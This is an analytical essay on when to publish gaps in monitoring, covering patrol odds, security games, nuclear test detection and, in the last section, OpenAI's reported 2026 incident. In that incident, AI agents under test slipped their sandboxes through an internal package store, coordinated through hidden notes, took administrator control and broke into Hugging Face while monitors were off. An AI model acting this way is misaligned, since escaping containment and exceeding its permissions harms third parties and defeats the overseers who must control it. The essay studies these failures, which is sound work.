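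On this evidence, the logs probably do more good than harm. A bank's customer can do nothing about a false certificate that the browser accepts, and before CT the bank often could not learn that it existed. Website owners have several defences against unwanted visitors, though many owners of small sites don't know they need them. The trade-off is worst for devices such as cameras and sensors that no longer get security updates, because their owners cannot shorten *T* and a logged name can only make the devices easier to find. Chrome's developers have argued that such devices should use private certificate authorities, which would keep their names out of the logs.

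## Patrols and inspections: publishing the odds and publishing the schedule

Some monitoring gaps stay open because there are too few inspectors. A new camera permanently closes the gap in the north stairwell, but moving a patrol car to an unwatched road leaves its previous road unwatched. Because such a gap stays open, *T* in the formula (*h* + *f*)(1 − *d*)*T* is the whole period being compared. In the car park example, publication did more harm than secrecy when *T* was that long.

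With patrols, unlike the stairwell, the operator can choose to publish either a schedule or odds. A schedule lists where the inspectors will be each day, so hostile readers also learn where they will be safe. Odds give only the chance of meeting an inspector, such as two in five on any road on any night, and a hostile reader may give up on learning that the chance is higher than he thought. Publishing the odds can therefore lower *h*, the number of hostile uses, which publication usually raised in the earlier cases.

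### Whether to name the watched roads

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) used the example of speeding drivers to work out when inspectors should reveal what they will check. He came to the question through school tests. Teachers worry that pupils will learn only what is on the test, much as drivers may slow down only where they expect police.

Suppose a driver gains 30 by speeding and pays a fine of 100 if police catch him. Police can watch 20 per cent of the roads. If they hide, he faces an expected fine of 20 wherever he drives, which is less than 30, so he speeds everywhere. If they announce which roads they are watching, the fine on those roads is certain, so he slows down on that 20 per cent and speeds only on the rest.

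With police on 40 per cent of the roads, the answer reverses, and hiding works better than announcing. If the police hide, the driver's expected fine is 40, more than the 30 he gains by speeding, so he slows down everywhere. Announcing the watched roads would let him speed on the other 60 per cent. Hiding becomes the better policy once coverage passes 30 per cent, the driver's gain divided by the fine.

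A police force that can watch only a few roads should therefore announce which ones, while a force that can watch more should keep its patrol locations secret. Lazear similarly concluded that pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what a test will cover, because a small chance that any given topic will come up won't get them to study everything.

Hiding patrol cars deters speeding only if drivers know roughly how many there are. A driver who believes that police watch a fifth of the roads, when they watch two fifths, expects an average fine of 20 and speeds. So a police force that watches more roads than drivers think has a reason to publish its odds while keeping its schedule secret.

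### Announcing part of the plan

The weaker force can do better than either of Lazear's two options by naming 60 per cent of the roads and announcing that all its cars will be somewhere among them. The chance of meeting police on a listed road is then 20 ÷ 60, or one in three, and the expected fine is 33. Drivers slow down on every listed road, which is three times as many roads as the police can watch.

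| Police can watch | Only the odds published | Watched roads named | Longer list named, cars hidden within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of roads | No roads free of speeding | 20% | 60% |
| 40% of roads | All roads free of speeding | 40% | 100%, since the list can include every road |

In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) worked out the general case, in which people differ in how much they gain from an offence. In their introductory example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain of being caught. Police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a one in two chance of being checked, and all 50 potential criminals offend. Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, eye colour is unrelated to crime, and police announce that they will check everyone with brown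 eyes. The 25 potential criminals with brown eyes are then certain of being caught, so only the 25 with blue eyes offend.

Whether such a split helps depends on how people respond to more policing. If the first patrols change little and later ones change a lot, concentrating patrols on one group prevents more crime than spreading them evenly. If the first patrols have the largest effect, even coverage is better. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police never need more than two groups, each with its own odds, to reach the lowest crime rate their resources allow.

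The result assumes that offenders can't easily move from one group to the other. That is true of groups defined by eye colour, but drivers may be able to take a different road.

Belgian police publish the place and approximate time of some radar speed checks. Eeckhout and colleagues studied records from Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003, covering 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. Police planned the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them among stretches of road, apparently regardless of how much people sped there. The researchers could therefore compare speeding with and without an announcement and estimate how much extra policing deters it. They concluded that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

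Publication let the Belgian police measure deterrence, which few operators can do, because it created two similar groups of drivers facing different odds. But if some speeders avoided the announced stretches and sped elsewhere, the comparison would count them as deterred, so the estimate is reliable only if few drivers did this.

### The checkpoint trial in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan that tested what happens when drivers can switch roads. The researchers worked with the state police on a campaign against drink-driving, which began with a pilot at 40 police stations in 2010 and continued at 183 stations in 2011. Drink-driving checks hardly existed before the campaign. At the control stations, surveyors saw police run a checkpoint on only seven of 925 nights.

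Each station's chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned each station to one of three plans. Some stations held every checkpoint at the best place on the best day of the week, others rotated among the three places on random days, and the control stations ran no campaign. In the main round, the researchers also randomly assigned the stations with checkpoints to hold one, two or three a week for two to three months. Checks ran from seven to ten in the evening.

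Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 35 per cent and night-time deaths by 36 per cent during the campaign and the 90 days after it. The figure for deaths is less certain because the numbers were small. The falls at stations with fixed checkpoints were too small to distinguish from chance. Across all stations with checkpoints, accidents fell by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent. The paper's abstract presents these combined figures as the effect of rotating checkpoints alone.

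The arrests suggest that drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were. At those stations, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks went by, and fewer where checks were more frequent. At the rotating stations, the number caught per night held steady, although the chief had thought two of the three locations less promising. The rotating checkpoints apparently left drivers without an attractive road to switch to.

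Police then planned one last check at every station, at the second-best place, and carried it out at 109 of them. They caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers at the rotating stations than at the controls. They also caught about a third fewer at the fixed stations, where nobody had checked that road before, though this estimate is imprecise. Banerjee and colleagues explain the surprising drop at the fixed stations by arguing that drivers who had met police on the best road assumed the second was risky too, and were more willing to try the third, where few drivers expected a checkpoint.

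The trial compared a predictable pattern with an unpredictable one. Drivers at both kinds of station had to discover the pattern for themselves, so the trial didn't test publication, but it does show how much less effective a schedule is once drivers know it. The researchers considered a randomised information campaign but dropped the idea because they couldn't be sure of reaching every driver in time.

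They simulated the announcement instead. Their model treats drivers choosing among three roads like gamblers choosing among three slot machines, who learn the odds on each road only by driving on it. The best plan for 20 checkpoints spreads them over 100 days and puts 60 per cent of them away from the favourite road. This reduces drink-driving by 67 per cent, and announcing the campaign to everyone at the start raises the reduction to 72 per cent. If drivers already have accurate beliefs about police habits, the reduction is 97 per cent without the announcement and practically complete with it.

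The last figures should be treated with caution because they rest on an estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint, and the standard error of that estimate is nearly as large as the estimate itself. Banerjee and colleagues also compare the simulated warning to the practice of American forces such as the Connecticut State Police, which announce the exact place and hours of a checkpoint. But the simulated drivers learn only that the campaign has started, not which road police will choose on a given night. The simulation therefore supports publishing the campaign and its odds, but provides little evidence about publishing the schedule.

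### Committing to odds in a security game

Drunk drivers want to get home, and most will take whichever road seems safe, but an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible also cares about what each target is worth. Researchers model this problem as a security game, in which a defender with too few guards to cover every target chooses how often to protect each one. The attacker learns those odds but not where the guards will be on a given day, and then picks the target where he expects to gain the most.

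Suppose there are two targets, worth 3 and 1, and one guard who stops any attack where he stands. If he guards the first target with probability *p*, an attack on it causes an expected loss of 3(1 − *p*). An attack on the second causes an expected loss of *p*, because it succeeds whenever he is at the first. The attacker picks the larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

**3(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 0.75**

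The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever target the attacker picks. Publishing these odds costs the defender nothing.

Publishing the daily schedule does raise the lowest loss the defender can achieve, from 0.75 to 1. On any day when the guard is at the second target, an attacker who has read the schedule can destroy the first and cause a loss of 3. The defender therefore has to keep the guard at the first target every day and accept a loss of 1 at the second.

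Randomness helps only if the odds reflect what the targets are worth. A guard who tosses a coin each morning leaves the first target open half the time, for an expected loss of 1.5, which is worse than the loss under the published schedule.

This arrangement follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The odds are public, like a cipher's method, and each day's random draw is secret, like its key, so a leaked draw exposes only one day's patrol.

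The defender may not need to know whether an attacker is watching. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that in many security games, the best odds to commit to when the attacker can observe them are also sound when the attacker can't. This result assumes that a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) reports, citing earlier research, that a defender who commits to odds keeps the advantage even if the attacker observes them imperfectly.

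Published odds can also prevent attacks altogether if the attacker has something to lose. Suppose he loses 2 if he is caught. If the guard is at the first target 65 per cent of the time, the attacker's expected result there is 3 × 0.35 − 2 × 0.65, or −0.25. At the second target it is 1 × 0.65 − 2 × 0.35, or −0.05. He does better by not attacking, so the defender loses nothing. The penalty makes no difference under a published schedule, because the attacker always knows which target is safe to attack.

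Guards who deter every attack never catch anyone, so a manager who sees no arrests will be tempted to send them home. An attacker who foresees this won't believe the published odds. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual answer, which is that a defender who chooses a placement every day can build a reputation for keeping to particular odds. This requires attackers to be able to see the record, but *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) points out that many do little surveillance, and that some defences, such as plainclothes police, are hard to observe. When attackers don't see the record, an operator's odds don't deter them unless it publishes those odds in a form that people believe.

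### Los Angeles airport and the port of Boston

Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers and dogs to cover its six inbound roads and eight terminals, according to Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. Its police used to staff one road checkpoint a day, keeping it in place all day and moving it in a repeating sequence. Anyone who watched for long enough could work out the schedule. Since August 2007, a program called ARMOR has chosen the placements at random, with odds weighted by the importance of each target.

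*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collects the evidence that ARMOR works. In calculations with the program's own model, three dog teams on its schedule protected the terminals better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal odds. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which people tried to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules beat equal odds in every version of the experiment, from those where players knew nothing about the defence to those where they knew the exact odds.

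Television stations, newspapers and *Newsweek* covered the system. Taylor and colleagues argue that the coverage does no harm, because the odds are calculated on the assumption that an attacker has studied them. They also report expert opinion that visibility helps deter attacks.

The evidence from the airport is thin. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but not conclusive. They give no count from before ARMOR for comparison, and a larger budget had by then allowed several checkpoints a day. Finding more weapons would also be ambiguous, since deterrence should leave fewer to find. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can count the attacks that security prevented, and that switching the system off on some days for comparison would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. The Rajasthan researchers could measure an effect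 because road accidents are common and they had more than two hundred stations to compare.

The US Coast Guard has used a similar program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) charts patrols before and after the program began. The old patrols peaked on one day of the week and nearly stopped on another, and the most valuable targets didn't consistently get the most visits. Under the program, the slack day disappeared and valuable targets got steady attention. The Coast Guard blurred the scale on the charts, so readers can see that the weekly pattern has gone but not how many patrols there were.

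A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity, with no increase in boats or staff, where there had been no documented reports before. This evidence is also weak, because the crews had received better patrol guidance at about the same time and half of the paper's authors worked for the Coast Guard. By early 2013 the program was also running at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013).

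The Boston program assumes that attackers will probably choose the better target but may choose a worse one, rather than that they calculate perfectly. In the two-target example, an attacker who tosses a coin causes an expected loss of 0.75 against a guard who follows the 75 per cent rule, but only 0.5 against a guard who never leaves the first target. A careful attacker would cause a loss of 1 against that second guard. The defender therefore has to choose odds that do reasonably well against both kinds of attacker. In simulations by An and colleagues, a plan based on moderately error-prone attackers beat one based on perfect attackers over the range that Coast Guard experts thought realistic, and its advantage grew when crews failed to patrol exactly as planned.

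### Where published odds do not deter

An attacker's mistakes are more harmful if the defence relies on deterrence. Suppose the attacker loses 2 if caught and the guard is at the first target 65 per cent of the time. If he believes the guard is there only 50 per cent of the time, he expects to gain 0.5 and attacks. The defender's expected loss is then 3 × 0.35, or 1.05, slightly more than under the published schedule.

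Watching patrols is an unreliable way to learn the odds. A Coast Guard user complained that in 60 days the Boston program had never started a patrol at four in the morning or four in the afternoon, and suspected a fault, but there was none. If there is one patrol a day and all 24 starting hours are equally likely, about two of those hours should go unused in 60 days. An attacker who had watched for the same 60 days might have concluded that four o'clock was safe, a mistake that publishing the odds could correct.

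Many people also learn the odds of getting caught only after it happens. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars through several years of speed-camera records. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of re-offending by 70 per cent. One explanation is that they had underestimated the risk from the cameras. Other drivers might learn the same thing from a published figure without being fined, though they could ignore a notice more easily than a ticket.

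The published odds also have to be true. In Rajasthan, stations carried out only about 63 per cent of the checkpoints assigned to them, so publishing the plan would have greatly overstated drivers' risk of being stopped. Inspectors may also miss things during a check, which is why auditors run covert tests of airport screening. An operator may be tempted to exaggerate on purpose. Eeckhout and colleagues recount that the criminologist Lawrence Sherman recommended following well-publicized crackdowns with secret reductions in policing, though he warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. Rajasthan's drivers seem to have learned from such experience. By the model's estimates, they expected the new campaign to last about three days, so the police needed a long one to convince them.

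Deterrence fails unless the penalty matters to the offender. If the fine is 25 and speeding is worth 30 to a driver, he will speed even if he is certain of being caught. An attacker who expects to die has little to fear from arrest, so published odds can only limit the damage he does, as in the first version of the two-target game. Raising the penalty may not make up for a low chance of being caught. In Lazear's model, a fine above 150 would deter everybody with police on only 20 per cent of the roads, but Dušek and Traxler found that higher fines added little to the effect of getting a ticket at all.

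Publishing the odds doesn't deter accidental failures. The accidents that became less common in Rajasthan began with a decision to drink and drive, which a driver can change. A driver whose tyre bursts has made no such decision, and if police aren't watching that road, he needs someone else to notice him. Published odds leave *f* unchanged and hardly raise *d*, because they don't tell passers-by where to look on a given night. A published schedule does tell them, but in the two-target game without a penalty it also adds 0.25 to the expected loss from each attack. It is therefore worth publishing only if the people who keep watch when the guard is absent prevent more than that much accidental harm per attack.

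## Nuclear test monitoring: what published detection limits teach a hidden tester

Governments look for secret nuclear tests with spy satellites, which may reveal the preparations, and seismometers, which record ground movements and may reveal the explosion. A satellite's orbit is predictable, so people at a test site can stop work while it passes. Seismometers run all the time, but they can miss a small explosion.

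In December 1995 the United States showed an Indian official a satellite photograph of India's test site. India did not test then, but in May 1998 it prepared and carried out several tests without the Americans noticing in time. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban publishes roughly how large an explosion must be for its network to identify it. Both disclosures could help a government that wants to test in secret, but it would have to give up far more to use the second. Nobody tests a nuclear weapon by accident, so *f* in the formula is zero and publication has to be justified by its effect on deliberate tests.

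### The photograph of December 1995

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 at Pokhran, in the Thar Desert. In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for another test there. Burr (2013) published declassified e-mails about the pictures for the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The analysts found the images "clear as mud". They noticed that some cables seemed to change shape from day to day, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

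On 10 December the State Department (1995) instructed the embassy in Delhi by telegram to arrange an urgent meeting with the prime minister's principal secretary, A. N. Varma. Ambassador Frank Wisner showed Varma a satellite photograph of the site and warned him that a test would backfire. According to Rediff, Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, later said that Wisner had permission to show "one of the photographs". Clark (2021) writes in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that the imagery showed vehicles and test equipment being moved.

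The meeting was a restricted disclosure, and the State Department wanted to avoid any public statement. But on 15 December the *New York Times* reported the suspected preparations, after a reporter followed up a lead from an expert outside the government. Fair (2005) recounts in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* that American officials had feared publicity would make it harder for Prime Minister Narasimha Rao to back down. Indian newspapers did urge him to defy the United States. Publicity also let outsiders check the claim, as Gupta and Pabian (1996) did in *Investigating the Allegations of Indian Nuclear Test Preparations in the Rajastan Desert*, using commercial satellite photographs, press reports and published scientific papers.

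Rao did not test. President Clinton telephoned him, and India's foreign minister denied that his country had planned a test. Washington took the denial as a sign that Rao had decided against testing, because India presumably knew that satellites would detect any further activity, which would discredit the minister.

The photograph's contribution is harder to judge. Best (1998) says in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, that many observers credited the American protests with stopping the test. But Rao was ambivalent about nuclear weapons and had economic reforms to protect. An Indian commentator in ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary* thinks he held back because elections were less than six months away and he expected severe sanctions. In January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising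 a test, and Burr concludes that this is what happened. If so, there may have been no test for the photograph to stop, though it could still have strengthened Rao's fear of sanctions by showing that the Americans were watching.

### What India changed

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party came to power in March 1998 after promising to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. The new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, decided on 8 April to test. India announced three explosions on 11 May and two more on 13 May.

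Clark makes the strongest case that India learned from the photograph. He argues that it gave India an excellent understanding of the cues American analysts used, and that workers at Pokhran then avoided them. They worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn, put netting over the shafts and hid the cables under sand and plants. Fair adds that they timed their work for gaps in satellite coverage.

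The hidden cables fit Clark's explanation best, because cables had puzzled the American analysts in 1995. But he infers the lesson from what India did later and cites no Indian planner who says they learned it from the photograph. Anyone hiding from an aerial camera might think of using netting and working at night. The *New York Times* had also told India that it was under satellite surveillance, so the photograph can only have added detail.

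India took other precautions unrelated to the photograph. Scientists travelled under false names and wore military fatigues at the site, radio messages used code words, and few ministers knew of the plan. Indian officials assured American diplomats that there would be no surprise tests. Clark also reports that India staged misleading preparations at a missile range more than a thousand miles away to divert the satellites. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official American review, said he would not give that story much credence.

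### What the Jeremiah review blamed

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave Jeremiah ten days to find out why nobody had predicted the tests. The report is still secret, but Jeremiah described its findings at a press conference on 2 June 1998, and the government released a list of his recommendations. When asked how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian success, he said "about equal".

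On the American side, he mainly blamed the mindset of officials and analysts, who had assumed that the BJP would drop its election promise once in office, as a Western party might. India's reassurances made this easier to believe. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) points out that five days after Vajpayee had decided to test, a CIA paper still suggested that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent.

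Jeremiah also found that the satellites took far more pictures than analysts could study, and said a great deal was left "on the cutting room floor". Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. Diamond (1998) reported for the Associated Press that no imagery analyst responsible for India was on alert on the Sunday night before the tests, when the first clear signs appeared. The car park's roof camera had the same kind of gap.

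After the tests, Jeremiah's team had ten analysts spend about five days on the old material, and they pieced together signs that something might have been going on, so India's concealment was incomplete. But by then the team knew which site and dates to examine. Pokhran had been busy for years, so a little extra movement in the last few days before the tests was hard to recognise as unusual.

A comparison of four episodes also argues against putting most of the blame on the photograph.

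| Episode | Had the US shown India the photograph? | Did the US see the preparations in time? | Did India test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | No | No | Yes |
| 1995 | No, not until it had seen the preparations | Yes | No |
| Spring 1996 | Yes | Partly | No |
| 1998 | Yes | No | Yes |

American monitoring failed in 1974, long before the photograph. According to Richelson, the official explanations for the 1974 and 1998 failures were "strikingly similar". The 1974 explanation blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies. In 1996 the Americans noticed new activity at Pokhran but apparently missed that India had placed at least one nuclear explosive in a shaft. Vajpayee, then in office for less than two weeks, called off that test because his government might not survive a confidence vote. Four episodes can't settle the question, but they show that American monitoring could fail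 even without a disclosure.

The photograph may have done more harm through its effect on the Americans. Officials Fair interviewed in 1999 said their colleagues had grown confident in sanctions and incentives, especially after the apparent success of 1995. Richelson thinks India's retreat that year may have helped convince analysts that it would not test in 1998.

### Whether the photograph was worth showing

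Jeremiah said that seeing what someone else is looking at gives you some insight into what to cover up, and that the United States had probably suffered "a little bit" from the disclosure. But he also thought that intelligence has no value if it stays inside a building, and that the disclosure had probably averted tests in 1995 and 1996.

If one round of tests does as much harm as another, the photograph prevented more than it allowed when

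**chance it stopped a test in 1995 > chance it cost the US a warning in 1998 × chance that a warning would have stopped the tests**

Suppose showing the photograph had only a 30 per cent chance of stopping a test in 1995 and was the sole cause of the failure in 1998. Showing it would still have been worthwhile unless a warning in 1998 had more than a 30 per cent chance of stopping India. Jeremiah personally thought a warning would not have worked. Many of Fair's interviewees agreed, because the United States had little leverage and India thought testing would soon become harder.

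Even if a warning hadn't stopped the tests, it might have given Washington a few weeks to work out how to keep Pakistan from following with its own, which it carried out on 28 May. The United States had no plan for that. Fair found that officials had never planned for an Indian test, despite years of signs that one might come, and she doesn't blame a lack of warning. The benefit of 1995 was also limited, since it was only a delay of 29 months.

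The calculation also compares showing the photograph with doing nothing, but Wisner could have given the same warning without a picture, which would have revealed that the Americans knew something but not exactly how they knew it. According to Clark, Wisner showed the photograph after the Indians demanded to know why the United States expected a test. A warning alone might therefore have been easier to dismiss, though nobody can say how Rao would have reacted.

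### What a limit of 500 tonnes means

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, the organisation set up to enforce it, runs a worldwide monitoring network with 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The network uses seismometers, instruments that detect the sound of explosions in the sea and the air, and instruments that sample the air for radioactive material.

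An underground explosion sends waves through the rock. A seismic station detects them if they are stronger than the background shaking from wind, surf and traffic. Seismologists then compare arrival times at several stations to work out where the waves came from.

Monitors also have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, which produces relatively strong compression waves, while an earthquake usually happens when rock slips along a fault, which produces relatively strong shear waves. A very small event may show up at one or two stations but be too faint for this comparison. A nuclear test therefore has to be larger to be identified than to be detected.

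Seismologists measure the size of an event by its magnitude, which rises with the logarithm of the explosive yield. A common formula for explosions in hard rock in geologically stable regions is

**magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT)**

An explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT thus has a magnitude of 4.45, and one of 500 tonnes about 4.2. Cutting the yield to a tenth lowers the magnitude by 0.75. The constants differ in other kinds of rock, and the spacing of stations varies by region, so any single worldwide limit is approximate.

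CTBTO (2026) puts the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and notes that the network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared. This fits a 2012 report by a committee of the US National Academies, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which put the network's seismic detection limit well below 1,000 tonnes worldwide for explosions that nobody had tried to muffle.

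India's tests show how seismologists can check a government's claims. India said its 1974 explosion yielded 15,000 tonnes, but seismic and other evidence suggested between 2,000 and 8,000. It claimed a total of a little over 55,000 tonnes for its tests on 11 May 1998, while some Western scientists estimated 10,000 to 15,000. According to Burr, the two tests India announced on 13 May did not register on any seismic system outside the country, so outsiders could not confirm that they had taken place.

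### What outside seismologists add

Many seismic stations, including some outside the treaty network, publish their recordings, and anyone with the right training can analyse them. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than 1,000 tonnes. Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards, seismologists at Columbia University, studied open recordings from a station at Mudanjiang in north-eastern China, about 370 kilometres from the test site. They compared the compression and shear waves with those from earthquakes and chemical explosions in the same region, and the event clearly looked like an explosion.

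The treaty network had also detected that test, so Kim and Richards's contribution was to identify it independently. Outsiders have also found much smaller events, and in 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported seismic evidence that North Korea had conducted a test of only a few tonnes on 12 May 2010. Kim, Richards and two colleagues later examined the same event and concluded that it was more like an earthquake. Detecting an event that small gives experts something to investigate, but they may still disagree about what it was.

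This scrutiny makes the published limit less useful to a hidden tester, because 500 tonnes is the smallest test the treaty network can identify, and others might notice smaller ones. A government that tests at 400 tonnes risks being noticed by a university with a good station nearby. The limit may also fall. In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment meant to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

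Researchers who help detect nuclear tests can face personal risks. Valerio and McCarthy (2026) report in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* that China has held the American seismologist Youlin Chen on spying charges since November 2024, according to his supporters and an American senator who calls the detention wrongful. Whatever the reason for the charges, a case like his may discourage others who study nuclear tests.

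### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 the State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding.

Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave more details on 17 February. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, China's test site, about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake or mining blasts. He also said China had muffled the explosion to weaken its signal. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegation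 "entirely unfounded" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

The station Yeaw cited belongs to the treaty network, so the CTBTO had the same recording. CTBTO (2026) responded that its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were "far below" the level at which the network can identify a test, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

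The two replies are compatible, but the first was easy to misread. Someone who read only that the network had detected nothing "consistent with" a test could have concluded that it had recorded nothing, or that it had ruled out a Chinese test. The second reply makes clear that the network did record something, but that its data were not enough to identify it.

The published limit helps readers judge both governments' claims. By the hard-rock formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT, a hundredth of the smallest yield the network can reliably identify. If China muffled an explosion, the true yield could have been much larger, but readers can't tell from the magnitude alone whether it did. The locations the CTBTO gave for the two events are also about 60 kilometres apart. If there was only one explosion, either one event was something else or the location estimates are well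 off, as they may be for such faint signals.

Publishing a gap helps outsiders judge disputed claims even when nobody can repair the gap soon. Without a published limit, China could present a lack of detections as proof of innocence, and the United States could say that the network would have missed a test anyway. With a published limit, outsiders know that this lack makes an ordinary test above roughly 500 tonnes very unlikely but is little evidence against a test of 5 tonnes.

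The treaty provides further ways to settle such disputes, including on-site inspections, but they are available only once it is in force. It still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

### What hiding costs the tester

At Pokhran, India could avoid the known cues without changing the bombs or what its scientists could learn from exploding them. Working at night and covering cables took planning and probably slowed the scientists down, but this burden was small compared with the value of the tests.

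A government that wants to stay below a seismic limit has to change the test itself, and a smaller explosion provides less information about how a large weapon will perform. The National Academies committee concluded in 2012 that a state could not be confident in modern two-stage thermonuclear weapons without tests of several thousand tonnes. It expected a completed treaty network and well-funded American monitoring to detect such tests, probably even if the tester tried to hide them.

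Suppose a full test is worth 100 to a government and precautions against detection cost 5 (both figures are invented). If the precautions leave the test unchanged, a hidden test is worth 95. If the government also has to shrink the test and therefore learns only a tenth as much, the hidden test is worth 5 (10 − 5). An additional expense of more than 5, perhaps for muffling, would then make the test not worth doing.

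Hiding a test can also deprive a government of the test's political value. India wanted other countries to treat it as a nuclear power and announced its explosions, including the two that no outside station had recorded. A government with that aim gains little from knowing how small a test must be to stay hidden.

Both disclosures concern surveillance, which Swire considered the clear case for secrecy. His reasoning fits the photograph much better than the detection limit. India could not easily have discovered for itself which details American analysts relied on, and it could use that knowledge with little effort. A state with competent seismologists can estimate the network's limit itself, for instance by checking the size of the smallest earthquakes in public catalogues. Publishing the limit therefore adds little to *h*, and may reduce it by warning governments that a larger test will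 probably be identified, much as published patrol odds can deter drivers.

The American analysts could also respond to what India had learned. Jeremiah said that after giving away some indicators, they needed to get better at finding others, and that nobody has to reveal everything. That would make it harder again for India to adapt, because it would have to guess what the analysts were now looking for. But new indicators help only if someone studies the pictures, and in 1998 there were too few people to do that.

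States also differ in how much they can learn from a test below the seismic limit. A country building its first weapons learns little from a very small explosion, while one with many past tests and good computer models can learn more by comparing the result with its old data. The published limit is therefore most useful to established nuclear powers such as the United States, Russia and China. These states have the least need for a large test, and until the treaty enters into force, it gives inspectors no right to visit their test sites when a station records a faint event nearby.

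## AI developers' reports on failures of their own monitoring

An AI developer that publishes a monitoring gap has a commercial interest in how the gap looks, because it is monitoring its own products, whereas the CTBTO publishes the limits of a network that monitors other parties' explosions. OpenAI published two accounts of such gaps in 2026. In August it explained how it had failed to notice its AI agents breaking into another company, Hugging Face. In September it reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI had begun to repair the first gap more than a month before it published the details, but it had no repair to offer for the second.

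### What a developer can watch

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, opening files and using other programs. Its developer can monitor its actions, network traffic and chain of thought. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review commands that need special permission before they run. Security tools like those MITRE tests look for scanning, odd use of passwords and other signs of an intruder. Chain-of-thought monitors are models that read an agent's reasoning along with its actions and look for cheating, deception or attempts to bypass safeguards.

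An agent's reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions alone do not. A log entry for a file download looks the same whether or not the agent had permission. During the July intrusion, one agent wrote that the attack it was taking part in was "arguably unauthorized."

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that chain-of-thought monitors already covered many of the company's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but did not run on the tests that led to the intrusion. Those tests measured how well models could attack software, so OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that would have blocked such work. The agents being tested therefore had fewer restraints than the company's products and less monitoring than its staff's coding agents.

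### Eight weeks of warnings

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Agents take it inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have no route to the internet. But they could fetch software from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August lists several occasions when the company's staff or tools detected part of this activity.

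| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incident response did not learn what it meant | Not recognised |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff let the test run on | Not recognised as dangerous |
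| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July | Partly recognised |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert, though transcripts recorded the agents' reasoning | Nothing | Recorded, but no monitor read it |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Noticed too late |

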